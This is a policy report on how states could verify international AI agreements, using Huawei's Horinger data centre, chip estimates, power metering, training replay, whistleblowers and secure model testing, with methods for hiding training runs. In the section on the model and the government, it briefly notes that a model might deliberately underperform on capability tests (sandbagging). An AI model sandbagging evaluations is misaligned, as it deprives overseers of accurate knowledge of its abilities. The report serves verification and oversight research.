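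| A training run of a given size took place there | Power use, data passing between chips, chip logs, saved copies of the model, staff | Operators could split up the run or disguise it as permitted work | Meters and records at the site, and staff who will talk |
| The model has a given capability | The model's answers and actions | The developer could hand over a weaker model | The model, or a supervised test of it |
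| The government knew | Orders, budgets, reports, officials' memories | Officials could give orders orally or deny receiving reports | Documents or witnesses from inside the government |

Which claims are easiest to check can vary. When a developer publishes a model for download, as DeepSeek does, anyone can test it, so a claim about its capability is easier to check than a claim about the chips used to train it. Outsiders also need evidence that links the claims. A neutral state might confirm that a data centre exists and that a Chinese company has a powerful new model, and still not know whether the company trained the model there.

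### A data centre and its chips

The Chinese technology company Huawei runs a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the site's computing capacity from commercial satellite images and public documents. Other researchers could therefore repeat most of the work.

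The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably do not house powerful AI chips, which give off far more heat than ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have many more. Cottier and Bye used the number, size and type of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. Their estimate was 286 megawatts in total.

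Small details suggested which buildings were running. In some images, the cooling-tower fans had coloured ghost images, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an online record of the site, also mentions water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be in use. The researchers expected the fourth to start in December, partly because a local government notice in September had described it as complete.

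The evidence about the chips is much less direct, because nobody saw any. Cottier and Bye started from estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips were installed about four months after they were sold. They estimated that the three buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips. Together these would have the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The best estimate is only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

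Outsiders can reasonably assume that Huawei filled its own buildings with its own chips. The make of DeepSeek's chips is in dispute, since an American official said in February that the company probably held banned Nvidia chips at a data centre in the same region. A neutral state could confirm from satellite images that DeepSeek's data centre exists, but not whether it contains smuggled chips, because cooling towers look much the same whichever company made the chips below them.

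Inspectors inside the building could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat. They would prefer chips that carry a secret digital key, which is harder to copy.

The accused state sometimes publicises the buildings itself. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, reaching 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capacity as equivalent to 160,000 petaflops, counting simple 8-bit calculations. That would be 44% of the regional total if Chinese officials also counted 8-bit calculations, or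 about 22% if they counted 16-bit calculations, which AI chips do about half as fast. The official total is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate but too vague to confirm it.

Estimates for the whole country are much rougher than those for a single site. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), who have tracked more than 1,000 sites themselves, found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published figures for China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a site once they know its location, so a neutral state can check an accusation far more easily if the accuser gives the location than if it only describes a secret data centre somewhere in China.

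### What the chips computed

It is harder to establish whether anyone trained a model at a site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). DeepSeek used about four times that many to train its R1 model. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

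If Epoch AI is right about Horinger's speed, its chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours at the 50% efficiency the draft treaty assumes. Epoch AI lists only seven high-resolution images of the site, and even daily photographs could easily miss a run that short. The largest models take months to train, which gives outsiders more time to notice, but a busy data centre looks the same in a photograph whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

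Outsiders can learn more from a data centre's power use. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, thousands of chips started and stopped together, making the data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise this pattern at little cost, for instance by adding servers to the job gradually.

Inspectors would get better evidence by repeating part of the training. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. If it also keeps the data and settings, inspectors can start from one copy, repeat the next short stretch of training, and see whether they arrive at the next copy. They would do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model. They would then compare the total computation they had confirmed with what the site's chips could have done in the same period. A large gap would suggest that the chips had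 run something undeclared.

Even an honest developer may declare fewer operations than its chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five times the draft treaty's limit, and inspectors would have to account for it before they could rule out a forbidden run.

This method depends on records from the accused state, so it would do more to clear an innocent government than to convict a guilty one. If it were cheap and reliable, refusing to use it would look suspicious. But until somebody builds a data centre that both sides trust, a government can reasonably refuse on the grounds that its models might leak.

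*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Security features inside the chips could record what they run. Devices attached to the chips could intercept the data passing between them, and separate sensors could measure the chips' power use, to be compared with the declared work. The other three layers rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. States could start using those three with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect governments could get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress.

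The people who work on a large model are a promising source of information because there are so many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Builders, suppliers and accountants might also notice a secret project. But a government could confine the secret to a small, carefully vetted team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the programming.

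Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many such methods. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. "Low" means the method is politically hopeless or technically very difficult. The times in the table cover design and installation.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | High | Less than 1 year |
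| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | High | Less than 1 year |
| A register of AI chips, their owners and their locations | High | Less than 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips, so that they can serve customers but not train together efficiently | High | 1–2 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
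| Judging a task by the number of chips it uses | Low | Less than 1 year |
| Blocking the calculations that training needs | Low | 2–15 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings, which assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted security after the September 2001 attacks. A feasible method may also reveal little. They rate satellite imagery as highly feasible but doubt that it can distinguish AI data centres from others. Cottier and Bye did distinguish them at Horinger, but Huawei had left its cooling towers there in plain view.

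### Relying on another country's intelligence

Few governments could watch Chinese or American laboratories closely by themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on states with stronger ones. If the United States and China had an agreement, a third country might trust each to catch the other's violations, because each would have a strong interest in finding them.

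The argument is strongest when nobody is making accusations, because a biased accuser's silence is better evidence than its accusations. But silence could mislead if the United States were protecting a source or the two governments had privately agreed to overlook each other's violations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that third parties find intelligence harder to verify than most other evidence.

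The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on intelligence. It would have intelligence agencies and police in the member countries search for existing AI chips, using sales records, power consumption and whistleblower reports. A government might sabotage the search of its own territory, so the draft also provides for intelligence gathering and for challenge inspections, visits to sites that another member finds suspicious. It protects whistleblowers, partly so that people will report new clusters of chips. The United States and China would also keep checking on each other independently.

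An accuser that asks for a challenge inspection has to name a place, and other governments can then judge the accusation by what the inspectors find. If the draft treaty's technical body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, their owner would have to switch them off. A rival would gain from the shutdown, so it would have a reason to raise doubts and prolong them.

Baker and colleagues describe a more gradual response to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then examine one site or team more closely, then demand more of its records, and call for a pause only in extreme cases. A neutral state could support the early steps without endorsing the accusation.

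Neutral states would also have more reason to believe a whistleblower who went to an inspectorate than one who went to the CIA. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet laboratory staff regularly and in person, so that employers cannot easily stop employees from talking. Inspectors could offer rewards, but might pay only for allegations they had confirmed independently, because the money could otherwise tempt people to invent some.

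### The model and the government

Outsiders need the owner's cooperation to test a secret model. Some AI chips can run an approved program on encrypted data and release only the result, a feature called Confidential Computing. One country could use this feature to test another's model without being able to copy the model, and the owner would not see the test questions. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic. Scher and Thiergart give such secure tests a medium rating and expect them to take one to four years, because existing chips may not withstand the best state hackers.

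The owner could still submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Testers could guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model they tested with one of the model in daily use. The developer might also have trained the model to do badly on tests, or the model might underperform deliberately. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems. Witnesses who see a model break into a practice network therefore know it can do so, but if it fails, they can't be sure it lacks the ability.

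No sensor can detect whether a government knew about a training run. Baker and colleagues would make this easier to judge by requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations. A government can usually expect to discover a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so if it reported the company, it was probably not involved. Silence would suggest complicity, but it would be imperfect evidence because some governments supervise their companies badly. When American agencies called the Chinese government "likely" aware of distillation in September 2026, they could not point to any such duty to report.

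### Repeating a test of danger

If a government warns that a kind of AI training is dangerous and shares the test behind the warning, its rival can repeat the test on its own models, with its own staff and chips. The rival does not need to inspect anyone's data centre. If the dangerous behaviour appears, the rival has seen it for itself, and the government's motives for giving the warning matter much less.

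To check the result, the rival would need to know what the testers asked the model to do, what tools they gave it, how many attempts they allowed and how they scored the answers. The number of attempts matters because a model that does something alarming once in 10,000 attempts is a different problem from one that does it every other time. If the warning concerned a training method, the rival would also need enough detail to try the method, perhaps on a small model.

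A failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour would be weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose the rival puts the chance that the warning is right at 20%. If it is right, the rival's scientists would reproduce the behaviour only 60% of the time, because their model might be too weak or they might test it badly. If it is wrong, they would get a positive result by accident 5% of the time. A positive result would raise the estimate to 75%, while a negative one would lower it only to about 10%. The rival's government might keep a positive result secret so that its laboratories could carry on, but it would still know that the warning was probably right.

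Some tests are dangerous to share. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may contain the knowledge that a weapon builder lacks, and others could use a recipe that reliably produces a harmful model to make one. A developer that has seen a test can also train its models to pass it.

The releasing state could share a protocol that leaves out the hazardous material but describes the test's design, its scoring and a few harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Foreign scientists could judge whether the method was sound and repeat the harmless tasks. Doubters would still have to take the rest on trust, as they do with any declassified report.

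The two governments could instead choose a laboratory together. It would see the whole test, run it on models from both countries and publish only the results. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much information can leave a shared facility and employing staff who live on site and have little outside contact. They also say two countries could jointly build an AI system to do the testing. Baker and colleagues point out that, unlike a human inspector, such a system could have its memory wiped afterwards.

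In reciprocal testing, each country would run its own secret test on the other's model under secure conditions. Each would learn something about the other's model without revealing its questions. But a government told only that its model had failed might suspect that any model would fail. The testers could address this by adding several other models under code numbers, including some that both sides already knew to be harmless. If the harmless models passed and the suspect model failed, the result would be harder to dismiss.

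Even a successful repetition might not lead to a halt, because the two governments could disagree about which rule would prevent the behavior even if they agreed that it was dangerous. Baker and colleagues caution that a limit on computing power or on a test score may not capture the danger that worries policymakers.

### Small, dispersed and mixed training

These checks work best on large data centres. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. By the draft treaty's calculations, however, 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so a laboratory could break the treaty with a cluster that foreign intelligence services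 might never find. The draft would require inspectors to monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, a number that would need two years for the same run, but someone would first have to find or declare the group.

Small clusters can also train more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If that pace continued, about 120 would be enough in 2026.

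A state could also spread a large training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 chips divided among 20 data centres and connected by fast cables. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and use about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Hundreds of existing data centres are larger. Even if the arrangement cost 30% more than a single site, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

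Tracking chips from the factory would help more than searching for buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. But factories have already sold millions of these chips, and no central register records where they went. Spreading a training run across many sites also involves more people, and Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers might still expose a scheme that inspectors and satellites had missed.

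An operator can also hide training among ordinary work at a known site. The same chips can run a model for customers by day and train a new one at night. Developers increasingly use finished models to write training material for new ones, so even an honest operator may struggle to say where ordinary use ends and training begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers, but do not insist on it, because companies often house them together and separating them would be inconvenient.

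Measurement errors can also hide cheating. Suppose inspectors at Horinger could account for 95% of what the chips had done. At the same 50% efficiency, the remaining 5% could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. If an engineer at the site told a foreign intelligence service about such a run, inspectors might be unable to confirm it or rule it out from the meter readings, and other governments would have to decide how far to trust the engineer and the service that passed on the report.
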